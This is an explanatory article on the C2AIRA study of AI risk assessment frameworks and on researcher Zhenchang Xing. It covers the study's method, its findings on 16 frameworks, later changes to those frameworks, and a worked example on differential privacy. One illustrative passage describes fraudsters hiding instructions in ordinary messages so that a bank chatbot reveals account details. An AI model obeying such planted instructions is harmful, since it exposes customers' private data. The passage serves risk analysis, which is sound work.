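# Zhenchang Xing and the C2AIRA study of AI risk assessment frameworks

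## The 2023 study, its authors and its method

C2AIRA, short for "concrete and connected AI risk assessment", is a set of requirements for the frameworks that organisations use to assess the risks of their AI systems. Seven researchers at Data61, the data and digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, proposed it in 2023 after reviewing 16 existing frameworks from governments, companies and non-profits. C2AIRA specifies what a good framework would contain, so it can't be used directly to assess a chatbot or a credit-scoring system.

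An AI risk assessment framework is a published method for finding and judging what could go wrong with an AI system. Most are questionnaires. A development team might have to say whether its system keeps logs an auditor could follow, or whether the people it affects can seek redress. Some frameworks also suggest remedies.

*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of published sets of AI ethics principles at nearly one hundred and describes them as too high-level to put into practice. A programmer cannot work out from a principle such as fairness what to build or what to test. Technical research had concentrated on algorithms for the few principles that can be expressed mathematically, mainly privacy and fairness. Risk assessment frameworks fall between the principles and the algorithms, because they turn principles into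 questions about a particular system.

But these frameworks multiplied as well. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that this left people responsible for an AI system without a clear picture of which frameworks existed, which one suited their situation, or how well any of them worked. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch did list 167 sets of AI guidelines as of March 2023, and EY and Trilateral Research had published a survey of risk assessment methods in January 2022. The Data61 team thought the survey was broad but lacked a detailed analysis of the individual frameworks, so they set out to supply one.

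### Xing and the Data61 team

Zhenchang Xing, the fifth of the seven authors, is a software engineering researcher. CSIRO describes him as a Senior Principal Research Scientist and the science leader of its software engineering for AI team. According to his profile at the TUM Institute for Advanced Study in Munich, he took up his post at Data61 in March 2022 after positions at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Australian National University. The institute appointed him to a senior fellowship in 2024. He appears to still be at Data61, because his profile for a 2026 software engineering conference on Researchr, a website for academic conferences, lists that affiliation.

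Most of Xing's research concerns ordinary software. He works on software quality and on knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. In programming, a knowledge graph might link a function in a code library to the warnings in its documentation, so that a programmer sees the relevant warning when it is needed. Xing and his co-authors won an award in 2018 for a paper on such a graph. On the Australian National University's *Zhenchang Xing* page, he describes his field as a search for the answer to one question: "how can we build complex systems simply?"

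The 2022 roadmap brought that engineering outlook to responsible AI, which means developing and using AI to benefit people, society and the environment while keeping the risk of harm low. Xing was the last of its five authors, and the paper is dated 17 March 2022, the month he joined Data61. Lu and colleagues reviewed 159 studies that offered concrete solutions, excluding those that only discussed high-level frameworks. They sorted the solutions into three areas: governance (of the industry, the organisation and the team), the development process, and the design of the system. They suggested, among other things, that organisations write checklists for ethical risk together with the people who have to use them. The paper won a distinguished paper award at the first International Conference on AI Engineering (CAIN).

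Four of the roadmap's five authors later co-wrote the C2AIRA paper: Xing, Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and Jon Whittle. Boming Xia was the lead author, and Harsha Perera and Yue Liu were the other co-authors. Zhu also represents Australia on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, according to CSIRO's *Liming Zhu* page.

Xia and colleagues had two slots at CAIN 2023. They presented the paper on 16 May 2023 in a 20-minute slot, during an online session on trust that Xing chaired. The second slot was eight minutes long, in Melbourne on 20 May, in a session that Ipek Ozkaya of Carnegie Mellon University chaired. Xing's role as chair was to run the online session, so it is not evidence that he gave the talk. He is not listed as an author on the two later papers about CSIRO's Question Bank, a collection of risk questions that grew out of the study, but the other six C2AIRA authors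 are.

Xing seems to have made no public statement about C2AIRA or AI risk assessment. The nearest thing is the abstract of a talk he gave in Melbourne on 15 May 2023, the day before the online session. In *Testing Generative Large Language Model*, Xing (2023) asked whether anyone can fully test a system such as ChatGPT. He argued that each prompt in effect creates a customised version of the model with its own abilities, so a tester may only ever examine one version and never the model itself. He doubted that established methods, such as metamorphic testing, would carry over to open-ended tasks. Metamorphic testing checks that a known change to the input produces the expected change in the output. He also asked how developers could test for and correct ethical problems and hallucinations, and warned that his own proposals would probably be wrong. The abstract does not mention questionnaires,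 but the same doubt applies to them, because a team's answer about whether it has tested for harmful output is only as reliable as the test it used.

### From "concrete" to "concrete and connected"

The team posted the first version of the paper on arXiv, a site for research preprints, under a different title. That version's discussion section covered only concreteness, meaning how far a framework gives its users instructions on what to do. The team later made connectedness a second requirement and put both words in the title. They had already asked in the first version that questions at one level of an organisation link to those at other levels, but they had treated this as one of the qualities of a concrete framework.

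They also revised their account of the method. In the earlier text, one researcher extracted the data and another checked the results. In the final version, two researchers extracted the data independently, checked it and settled their differences by discussion. The second procedure is stricter, and the authors do not explain whether they repeated the work or only described it more fully.

### The principles and the risk factors

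Frameworks from different countries use different vocabularies, so the team needed a common scale. It chose Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which the Australian government published in 2019. There are eight, and Xia and colleagues tied each one to the risks it should reduce:

- **Human, societal and environmental wellbeing:** harm to people, society or the environment.
- **Human-centred values:** violations of human rights and dignity.
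- **Fairness:** bias and discrimination against individuals or groups.
- **Privacy protection and security:** data breaches and misuse of data.
- **Reliability and safety:** system failures and accidents.
- **Transparency and explainability:** a lack of understanding or trust, because people cannot see how the system works.
- **Contestability:** a lack of recourse for people who want to challenge a decision.
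- **Accountability:** harm for which nobody is clearly responsible.

The C2AIRA paper adopts this list without much argument. In *QB4AIRA*, the first of the Question Bank papers, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) explained that the Australian principles closely match similar ones from around the world. That is broadly true, though the lists group the principles differently. The 2022 roadmap used seven principles adapted from a Harvard mapping study, and included the right to challenge a decision under human control of technology. The Australian list makes contestability a separate principle. A framework that deals with appeals under another name could therefore seem to lack contestability, depending on how the reviewers read it.

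The team also sorted risks by their place in the chain of events that leads to harm. It adapted the categories from the emergency management plan of Colac Otway, a shire in the state of Victoria. The plan has a section headed "Hazard, Exposure, Vulnerability and Resilience", and the team kept the first three terms but replaced the fourth with "mitigation risk". A bank's customer-service chatbot can illustrate all four categories.

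- **Hazard** is a source of harm. Here it could be fraudsters who write messages designed to make the chatbot reveal account details.
- **Exposure** means the people, property or systems within the hazard's reach, such as the customers whose records the chatbot can open.
- **Vulnerability** is a weakness in the AI system that lets the harm happen. The chatbot might obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in an ordinary-looking message.
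- **Mitigation risk** covers both the new risks that a protective measure creates and the risks that remain once it is in place. A filter against suspicious messages might lock out honest customers, and some attacks would still get through.

Xia and colleagues define hazards inconsistently. They describe them first as dangerous conditions "arising from AI systems or related activities/artifacts", and then as sources of harm "external to AI systems". The fraudsters fit the second description well enough, but a lending model that wrongly turns down applicants from one suburb is harder to place. The refusals arise from the system, so they are a hazard under the first description. Under the second, nothing inside the system can be a hazard, so the fault must be a vulnerability. A reviewer could call the wrongful refusal the hazard and the skew in the model the vulnerability, but the definitions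 don't settle the matter, and two careful reviewers could label the same question differently.

### How the team chose its 16 frameworks

The paper is a systematic mapping study, a literature review that follows a set protocol to classify existing work in a field and identify gaps. The team's two main questions were what characteristics the existing frameworks have (who published them, which principles they cover, who carries out the assessment and on whom, and where they apply) and how the frameworks assess risk, from inputs through process to outputs.

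The authors ran their search in November 2022. They used four digital libraries (ACM, IEEE, ScienceDirect and Springer) and Google Scholar for academic papers, and Google's ordinary search engine for everything else. A result had to match three groups of words: a term for AI or machine learning, either "impact" or "risk", and some form of "assess", "evaluate", "measure", "mitigate" or "manage". They then followed references and citations to find work the search had missed, which reviewers call snowballing.

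The researchers reviewed the versions available when they searched. For example, they read the August 2022 second draft of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

The fullest account of the next step came later, from Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*. The search and snowballing produced 63 sources, and a quality check cut these to 16. All 16 were grey literature, meaning documents that governments, companies and other bodies publish outside academic journals. (The 2023 paper calls them "industrial" frameworks, although many came from governments.)

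The two papers give different reasons why the final selection included no academic work. In 2023 the team said that it excluded academic papers because it wanted frameworks in current use, and because the papers either discussed industrial frameworks it had already found or lacked detail on how to assess risk. In 2024, Lee and colleagues described a scoring system. The team judged academic papers on four quality criteria and grey literature on six, giving 1 point for meeting a criterion, 0.5 for partly meeting it and 0 for failing it. It dropped academic papers that scored below 2 and grey literature that scored below 3, half the possible total in each case. Every academic paper may have scored below 2, or the team may have removed some for the reasons it gave in 2023, and anyone repeating the selection would need to know which.

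The 2023 study scored concreteness separately on the same scale, with 1 for concrete, 0.5 for relatively concrete and 0 for not concrete. The authors knew that people could disagree about what the word means, so they first ran a small pilot study to reach a rough agreement. One author then scored the sources and two others reviewed the scores. This is a reasonable precaution, but weaker than having three people score separately, since a reviewer who has seen a score may be inclined to accept it. In their discussion of validity, the authors give no figure for how often the scorers agreed.

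Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that their search may have missed relevant work and that 16 frameworks may not represent everything available. They could include only public documents, so the methods that companies keep for internal use are absent. They call their way of judging concreteness "not foolproof", and they suggest that later studies add academic literature and consult experts. Most of these admissions are new in the final version. In the earlier version, they presented their choice of search terms as a way to make sure they covered all the relevant work.

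The study's design also limits what it can show. The authors said that they wanted to know how effective the frameworks were, but they studied documents. A close reading can establish which questions a framework contains and what it leaves out. Only observing the framework in use could show whether a team that answers those questions ends up with a safer system.

The team chose frameworks that were relatively concrete, so its sample of 16 cannot show how common concreteness is among AI risk frameworks in general. If most of the 16 gave clear steps, that would partly reflect how they were chosen. But when even these frameworks leave out who should do what, or with which resources, the vaguer ones the team set aside are unlikely to do better.

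## What the review found in 16 frameworks

Thirteen of the 16 frameworks are built around a questionnaire or checklist. Xia and colleagues call these frameworks procedural because they set out inputs, steps and outputs. They call the other three descriptive because these offer general guidance that each organisation has to adapt. Government agencies published or helped to publish nine frameworks, non-profits published six, and Microsoft published one. Ten were published or last updated in 2022.

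In the table, "specified" means the authors found clear measures for reducing risks, and "touched on" means they found such measures mentioned without clear detail.

| Framework | Publisher | Type | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US | Descriptive | Touched on |
| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI | European Commission's expert group on AI | Procedural | Specified |
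| Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool | Government of Canada | Procedural | Specified |
| Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment | Dutch interior ministry | Procedural | Touched on |
| AI and data protection risk toolkit | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | Procedural | None |
| Model AI Governance Framework | Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore | Descriptive | Specified |
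| AI Assurance Framework | New South Wales government, Australia | Procedural | Touched on |
| Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit | GovEx, San Francisco and partners, US | Procedural | None |
| AI assessment tool | Pennsylvania Office of Administration, US | Procedural | None |
| Model rules on impact assessment | European Law Institute | Procedural | Specified |
| AI for Children toolkit | World Economic Forum | Procedural | Specified |
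| Recommended practice on human well-being | IEEE, an engineering association, US | Descriptive | Touched on |
| Responsible AI impact assessment template | Microsoft, US | Procedural | None |
| Algorithmic impact assessment in healthcare | Ada Lovelace Institute, UK | Procedural | Touched on |
| AI impact assessment | ECP, Netherlands | Procedural | Touched on |
| Impact assessment tool for public authorities | AlgorithmWatch, Germany | Procedural | Touched on |

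The paper's text doesn't always match its table. The authors count six American frameworks in the text but list five in the table, and only five brings the total to 16. In one passage they give the healthcare assessment the number that belongs to ECP's framework. They also date Canada's tool to 2021 in the text and 2019 in the table. The table is right, because Canada has required the assessment since April 2019, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). These discrepancies don't change the main findings.

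### Which principles, people and stages the frameworks cover

Eleven of the 16 frameworks state their ethical principles, and all 11 include wellbeing and human-centred values. Ten also include fairness, reliability and safety, and transparency and explainability. The exception is the IEEE's, which is mainly about wellbeing. Nine cover privacy and security. According to the review, Singapore's does not, although the country's data protection regulator published it.

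Only five frameworks include contestability, the chance to challenge a decision. They come from NIST, the European Commission's group, the World Economic Forum, Microsoft and AlgorithmWatch. With some of the others, the council might never consider how a family could appeal against its place in the queue. But this count depends partly on labels. Canada's tool is one of the five frameworks that state no principles, yet its current version includes questions about the recourse process. The count for accountability is also uncertain. It is eight in the text but seven in the table, because the table's entry for the World Economic Forum omits it.

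The council would then have to decide who takes part. Only ten of the frameworks name the people they are meant for, but Xia and colleagues conclude that all 16 have the same basic arrangement, in which the people who set or enforce AI policy assess the work of the development team. They presumably inferred this for the other six. The development team usually means managers, data scientists and programmers. Only NIST's framework extends much further, to people who deploy and operate the system. Just three frameworks (NIST's, the European one and the one from New South Wales) cover the people who buy AI systems. This is a serious gap for the council, which is more likely to buy its housing software than to write it.

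The authors divide the life of an AI system into six stages: planning and requirements, design, implementation, testing, deployment, and operation and monitoring. Nine frameworks specify which stages they apply to, and six of those cover all of them. Pennsylvania's covers only planning and design. Canada's covered those two and testing when the team reviewed it. The healthcare assessment covers every stage except implementation, yet the authors group it with the frameworks that concentrate on early stages, which is odd.

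A framework can cover every stage of a system's life without sorting its questions by stage. The ICO's toolkit is the only one of the 16 that organises its assessment this way, so a team about to deploy a system can go straight to the relevant part. The Dutch ministry's assessment has a coarser division into input, throughput and output (roughly, what goes into the algorithm, how it works and what comes out). But it is the only framework that specifies who should answer the questions at each stage, so the council would know when to call in a lawyer or a data scientist.

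Most of the frameworks are meant for any sector. Three are for public bodies, one is for systems that may affect children, and one is for a medical imaging platform planned by the UK's National Health Service. Xia and colleagues found that the general frameworks give little guidance on adapting them to a particular organisation, sector or region.

### How answers become a result

The input to every procedural framework is a set of answers. The European and Canadian frameworks are interactive websites, the ICO's and Pennsylvania's are spreadsheets, and Microsoft and the Ada Lovelace Institute provide templates. The other seven print their questions in a report. The authors found four ways of organising the questions:

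- **By risk or principle**, as in the frameworks from the European Commission's group, the ICO, New South Wales, GovEx, the World Economic Forum and AlgorithmWatch.
- **By stage of development**, as in the Dutch ministry's and again the ICO's, which combines both methods.
- **By component**, such as the data or the algorithm, as in Canada's and Pennsylvania's.
- **By description and requirements**, as in those from the European Law Institute, Microsoft, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ECP. Here the team describes its system and considers whether it meets certain requirements.

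Earlier in the paper, the authors give a different list of frameworks that organise their questions by principle: NIST's, the European one, the World Economic Forum's, Microsoft's and AlgorithmWatch's. Only three frameworks are on both lists. The later list omits NIST's because it is descriptive, but that doesn't explain why Microsoft's template moves to another category.

Once the questions are answered, the European tool automatically produces a chart of the risk level for each principle, and the Canadian tool calculates scores and an overall impact level. With the other procedural frameworks, people have to read the answers and judge the risks themselves, consulting others if necessary. The European Law Institute's rules require the assessors to write a report. The remaining ten don't, although the completed questionnaire can serve as one.

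Xia and colleagues argue that this process leaves the results subjective. An assessor's beliefs and experience influence the answers, and most frameworks don't require a reliable method for reaching them. One data scientist might call the housing system fair after comparing outcomes for several groups of applicants, while another might say the same because nobody has complained. The authors want objective tools and techniques to support the answers. They mention that Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing tool for this kind of purpose, in May 2022, but it is not among the 16 frameworks.

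This is a reasonable argument, but the researchers didn't ask two teams to assess the same system, so they can't say how much their answers would differ.

Automatic scoring doesn't solve the problem either, because the software calculates from whatever people enter. For example, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. It then places the project in one of four levels, and the level determines which safeguards the government department must adopt.

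A project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III, "high impact". If it has 61 mitigation points, it stays in Level III. A 62nd point takes it past the 80% threshold, which lowers its risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves it to Level II, "moderate impact", which can reduce what the department has to do.

The Secretariat also tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets little or no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It isn't cautious for risk questions, where a department that hasn't found out whether the harm from a wrong decision is reversible could get a lower risk score than one that knows it is irreversible. Departments must be ready to show evidence for their answers where applicable and must publish the final results, so outsiders have some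 chance to spot a careless assessment.

### What happens after a team finds a risk

Five of the 16 frameworks specify mitigation measures, seven mention them briefly and four omit them. The authors conclude that many frameworks can help an organisation find a problem but offer little help in fixing it.

Some of these classifications are doubtful. The study lists the ICO's toolkit among the four that omit mitigation, but the ICO's *AI and data protection risk toolkit* page describes it as practical support to "reduce the risks" to people's rights and freedoms. The study's description of the ICO and Pennsylvania spreadsheets also mentions checks against recommended practices for minimising problems. Singapore's framework is classified as descriptive, which by the study's definition means that it doesn't refer to specific solutions, but it is also counted among the five that specify mitigation.

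The team also looked for the four risk factors. No framework labels its questions by risk factor, so the researchers sorted them themselves. They found vulnerability in all 16 frameworks, and hazard and exposure in 15, all except Pennsylvania's tool. These counts don't measure how well the frameworks cover each factor. The healthcare assessment, for instance, concentrates on hazards and only touches on exposure and vulnerability, but it counts towards all three. The exact numbers are also less reliable because the line between hazard and vulnerability is unclear.

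Mitigation risk is the clearest gap. Only the New South Wales and ECP frameworks cover it, and the authors quote one question from each. The New South Wales question is "Are there any residual risks?" The ECP question is whether the system could still cause significant or irreversible harm after the planned measures are taken into account. Both are mainly about the harm that remains, and neither directly addresses whether a safeguard could create a new problem, which is the other half of the authors' definition. The council could answer both without considering whether a new fraud filter would reject honest applicants.

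Later research has not closed this gap. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies the measures that other documents propose, but it does not evaluate how effective they are, what they cost or how they affect one another.

The frameworks also give little guidance on how to carry out an assessment. Half describe the procedure to some extent, but seven of those eight only list the steps. Only the Dutch ministry's framework specifies who takes part in each step. None details the resources required, such as data, tools and money, so the council couldn't budget for the work.

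The eight include two of the three descriptive frameworks but only six of the 13 procedural ones. This is surprising because the authors define procedural frameworks by their more detailed steps. In practice, the label seems to mean that a framework contains a questionnaire, and it doesn't guarantee instructions for running the assessment.

### Which findings are out of date

Several of the study's entries no longer hold.

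Canada's tool has changed the most. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page listed 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the page now lists 65 and 41. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a Canadian government document, lists that spring's revisions by section, and the World Privacy Forum reports that officials had already changed the scoring method over the years. The study recorded that the tool named no stakeholders and covered only planning, design and testing. The Secretariat now recommends a team from several disciplines and requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. It also tells them to involve privacy officials and diversity specialists. Teams complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's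 functions or scope change. The guidance lists the information to gather beforehand, but not the time or money the work will take.

The team had read NIST's framework in draft. NIST published the final version on 26 January 2023, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a supplement on generative AI from July 2024. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) notes that the specific actions proposed in the supplement include testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. NIST's guidance as a whole therefore now does more than touch on mitigation. The main framework is still voluntary and still has the four functions the study described (govern, map, measure and manage), so "descriptive" remains a fair label for it.

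NIST is also revising the finished version. The White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) page. The study recorded the draft as covering all eight Australian principles, including fairness and environmental wellbeing, so that entry will need checking against the new text.

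The UK's ICO still offers its toolkit as a spreadsheet, but the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, has changed the law behind it. According to *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*, by the compliance consultancy GDPRLocal, the Act gives people clearer rights to human review and to contest automated decisions, and the ICO is reviewing its AI guidance as a result. The study found only contestability missing from the toolkit, and that gap matters more now than it did in 2022 because of the new Act.

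The entry for Singapore's framework seems to need less correction. Irigoyen and colleagues still describe the framework as voluntary guidance. A company identifies the AI features that most affect people and chooses proportionate controls, such as robustness testing or human involvement in decisions. That fits the "descriptive" label, although such controls don't establish whether the framework really specifies mitigation.

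Later reviews overlap with the study without repeating its comparison of all 16 frameworks. The overview by Irigoyen and colleagues covers the Canadian, Singaporean and NIST frameworks again, and finds that current approaches often lack thorough testing in different kinds of organisation. (It also gives the old question counts for Canada's tool, which shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date.)

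*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) comes closest to the study's questions about people and stages. It places responsible AI tools in a grid, with stakeholder groups in the rows and lifecycle stages in the columns. The 2023 study counted the two separately, so its totals can't show whether designers, for example, have anything to use during testing. The 2025 review also checked whether each tool's creators had tried it out before publication, through case studies, experiments, pilots or real use.

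The 2023 study also left open whether a framework is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) addresses that question for the safety policies that AI companies write for their own most advanced models, scoring them against criteria instead of only cataloguing their contents.

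## What makes a risk assessment concrete and connected

Whether a question is concrete depends on who has to answer it, which Xia and colleagues call relative concreteness. A bank's managers might be satisfied with "Does our loan-scoring model protect customers' privacy?", because they can see from it what they are responsible for. The data scientist who trained the model can't do much with it, since it doesn't specify what to test or what result would be good enough.

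More detailed questions don't solve the problem on their own. The authors argue that even a specific-looking checklist works only if assessors have a standard, trustworthy way to complete each item. They therefore want reusable technical solutions at the lower levels of an organisation that match the policies at the top. (This makes their own scoring look rather crude. They gave each framework a single mark for concreteness, which can't show whether it was concrete for managers, for developers or for both.)

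### Trivialised concreteness

The authors also complain that many frameworks trivialise concreteness, which they do in three ways:

- **Reusing old concepts without solutions.** A framework might state that AI systems carry risks and that organisations should identify, document and mitigate them. That is true of almost any technology.
- **Sorting problems into types without solutions.** A framework might divide bias into bias from the data and bias from the algorithm, then offer no remedy for either.
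- **Pointing to outdated non-AI frameworks.** A framework might identify an important AI risk but refer the reader to an older method that doesn't suit AI.

Xia and colleagues don't say which of the 16 frameworks they are criticizing, or how many, so their complaint is hard to check. A method's age is also a poor guide to whether it suits AI. The researchers took their own risk factors from a shire's emergency plan and added AI-specific context, and they presumably find this adaptation missing elsewhere.

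The C2AIRA study treats abstract frameworks as useful because they can show an organisation where its practices need work, but it proposes two tests for them. The first, connectedness, is whether specific lower-level techniques support the high-level questions and measures. The second, clarity, is whether managers understand the assessment's inputs, process and outputs, and the people and resources it needs. A bank's managers, for example, wouldn't have to know how a privacy test works, but they should know how much they are relying on it.

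### The list of requirements

The paper divides its requirements for a C2AIRA framework into qualities, elements and processes.

A risk assessment framework should connect the assessment of risks with their mitigation, across the levels of an organisation and the stages of development. Its questions should be layered by how they depend on one another, so that nobody has to describe how a system protects personal data before establishing whether it holds any. According to the authors, only the European Commission group's tool achieves some of this, because its questions can change with earlier answers. The framework should also be extensible and adaptive, so that a bank could add questions about lending without starting again.

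A concrete and connected risk assessment framework should organise its questions and mitigations by ethical principle, stakeholder and development stage, and specify the regions and sectors it suits. It should cover all four risk factors (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and mitigation risk) and suggest reusable mitigations with their pros and cons. It should also fit the organisation's existing management. For example, a responsible AI risk committee could sit within the board's risk committee.

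The processes are the instructions for carrying out the assessment. For each step, the framework should specify the inputs, outputs, people involved and resources.

Taken literally, this means assessing 576 combinations of eight principles, six stages, three levels of stakeholder (industry, organisation and team) and four risk factors. Accounting for region and sector would add more. Xia and colleagues allow a framework to cover less if it connects well with others that cover the rest, but they don't explain who would maintain those connections as the frameworks change.

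### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

Xing and his co-authors point to design patterns, which in software engineering are reusable solutions to problems that often come up in a particular context. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) collects patterns from 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature. Xing was not one of its authors, but three of his C2AIRA co-authors were.

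The catalogue has governance patterns for organisations and regulators, process patterns for development teams, and product patterns to build into the AI system. Each entry describes a context, a problem and a solution, then lists benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. The list of drawbacks is especially relevant to C2AIRA because it gives each entry a set place to record mitigation risk. According to CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* page, adopting a pattern may bring additional risks and costs.

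The entry on risk assessment, CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment* ("RAI" means responsible AI), addresses the problem of how to assess an AI system's risks. Its solution is to design a new framework or extend the organisation's existing IT risk framework, working with the risk committee, the developers and prospective purchasers. Questions or checklists can guide the process, but the risk score should include concrete measurements. The entry lists three drawbacks: ratings can be subjective, organisations often assess a system only once, and assessment can take attention and resources away from reducing the risks.

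The entry doesn't specify which measurements to use, so on its own it would be too abstract for a developer. Its links to related patterns help, since one leads to a method for analysing product design and another to an approach for updating the assessment as the system changes.

According to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu* page, the catalogue has been adopted by the Digital Pathways of Australia's National AI Centre and by Australia's national framework for AI assurance in government. This shows that public bodies find the catalogue useful, but it doesn't show that systems built with it cause less harm.

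### An example: privacy in a loan-scoring model

The following hypothetical case applies Xia and colleagues' requirements to a bank that trains a loan-scoring model on past customers' records. Xia and colleagues don't work through a case from principle to mitigation themselves.

The bank starts with the principle of privacy protection and security. One specific risk is that an outsider could query the model to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the records came from a debt-relief programme, finding a person's record there would reveal that they had been in financial trouble. The managers could then ask, "Who can query the model, and what evidence do we have that they can't identify past customers?"

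To answer it, the data scientists attack their own model. They take equal numbers of training records and records the model has never seen, and check whether a program can use the model's outputs to tell the two groups apart. Guessing would be right half the time, so a much higher success rate means the model leaks information. Part of this work could be automated. Xia and colleagues mention a set of tools by Schwee and colleagues that produces a privacy risk report from a trained model.

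If the model fails the test, developers can turn to another entry in the catalogue, CSIRO's *Random Noise Data Generator*. It recommends differential privacy, which it describes as adding carefully tuned random noise to the training data. In its strict form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 1.11 when ε = 0.1. The developers choose ε, and a smaller value means more privacy but also more noise.

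Developers can also add the noise during training, to the updates that adjust the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested this method on neural networks in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* and found that accuracy fell much more for underrepresented groups. For example, a model that classified people by gender was less accurate for black faces than for white faces, and the gap was larger with the noise.

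According to *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), a private estimate for a group needs noise of scale 1/(εn), where n is the sample size. If the bank published repayment rates at ε = 0.1, the noise would be about 0.1 percentage points for a group of 10,000 customers and 10 percentage points for a group of 100.

A trained model is less predictable than this. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and 68 for an underrepresented one. But on two datasets of tabular records, which are closer to loan data, the minority group didn't always lose more accuracy. The effect also depends on the type of model. In *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, noise at ε = 0.1 barely changed a neural network's accuracy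 (84.1% to 84.0%) but reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, from 83.8% to 62.6%.

The bank would therefore have to measure accuracy for each group after adding the noise. It should also repeat the privacy test for each group, since the protection may be uneven too. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) compares privacy risks between groups, using datasets that include 30,000 credit records.

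CSIRO's catalogue is designed to record drawbacks, and its entry on noise lists lower accuracy as one. But the entry doesn't mention that the loss may be uneven. It also lists privacy and security as the only relevant principle, so nothing in it would prompt a team to check fairness.

Each link in the chain does a different job:

| If this is missing | What the bank loses |
|---|---|
| Principle | A reason to look for the risk, and a way to weigh it against others |
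| Specific risk | A target for the test, since "privacy" could also mean stolen passwords |
| Managers' question | A decision by someone with authority about how much risk to accept |
| Technical test | Evidence, so the managers' answer is only an opinion |
| Mitigation | A way to fix the leak it has found |
| New risk | Any warning that small groups may now get less accurate scores |

### Criticisms of the proposal

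C2AIRA's main weakness is that nobody had tried it when the authors proposed it. They derived the requirements from gaps in existing documents but didn't build a framework that met them. Such a framework might catch more risks, or it might be so long that busy teams rush through it.

What counts as concrete also remains a matter of judgement, and one way to study it would be to ask users. In *RiskLens* (2026), a study of a tool that informs risk assessments with past AI incidents, participants rated their own assessment plans on 11 qualities, including clarity and concreteness, before and after using the tool. Similar ratings could help compare frameworks, although people may consider a plan concrete and still overlook the biggest risk.

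Connecting questions doesn't make the answers true, and it can spread mistakes. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) examined two cybersecurity compliance platforms that copy an answer and its supporting evidence to every linked question. They estimate that a single answer produces about ten compliance claims (1 + 3 × 3) for a company using four frameworks, with an average of three links to each additional framework. In their example, a security scan covers only one of a product's three components, and the error carries over to four claims. They analyzed the platforms' design, not how people use them.

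C2AIRA doesn't require copied answers, but a layered questionnaire has a similar weakness. If the bank's team removes customers' names, it might then answer that the training data contain no personal information. The privacy questions might never appear, even though outsiders can sometimes identify people from the remaining details.

### Alternatives to questionnaires

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) takes its approach from system safety engineering. Khlaaf argues that most assessments of algorithms examine general properties without first defining where and how the system will operate. Without that definition, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its risks become unmanageable.

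Khlaaf's method starts with an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the system should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where a vehicle that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. Assessors consider five categories and how they interact: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, choose mitigations, and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

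This helps the bank because it would need a new assessment before using a car-loan model for mortgages, and the category for protected characteristics would prompt it to ask whom the added noise affects. But Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the probability of AI failures is an open problem. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a workbook in which assessors record the assumptions, calculations and uncertainties behind each estimate. This lets others challenge the estimate, though it may still be wrong.

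Khlaaf and CSIRO disagree about whether two older engineering methods suit AI. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways that parts of a system could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts with one bad outcome and works back to its causes. Khlaaf considers both unsuitable for AI because they come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates, while AI failures result systematically from design and data. CSIRO's catalogue recommends both methods, but with reservations that support much of Khlaaf's criticism. CSIRO acknowledges in its *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* entry that the method can't detect complex failures of a whole system, and warns in its *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* entry that the trees become complicated for larger systems.

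Recent tools automate some of the connections that C2AIRA calls for. In *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, Senior and Taylor describe an AI extension of the Spyderisk tool. The user draws a model of the system, and the software traces how one problem could lead to another and recommends controls. For example, corrupted training data can make the training unreliable, which produces a faulty model and then inaccurate predictions. Checking the model before use can interrupt this sequence. The extension is at an early stage and concentrates on accuracy and fairness.

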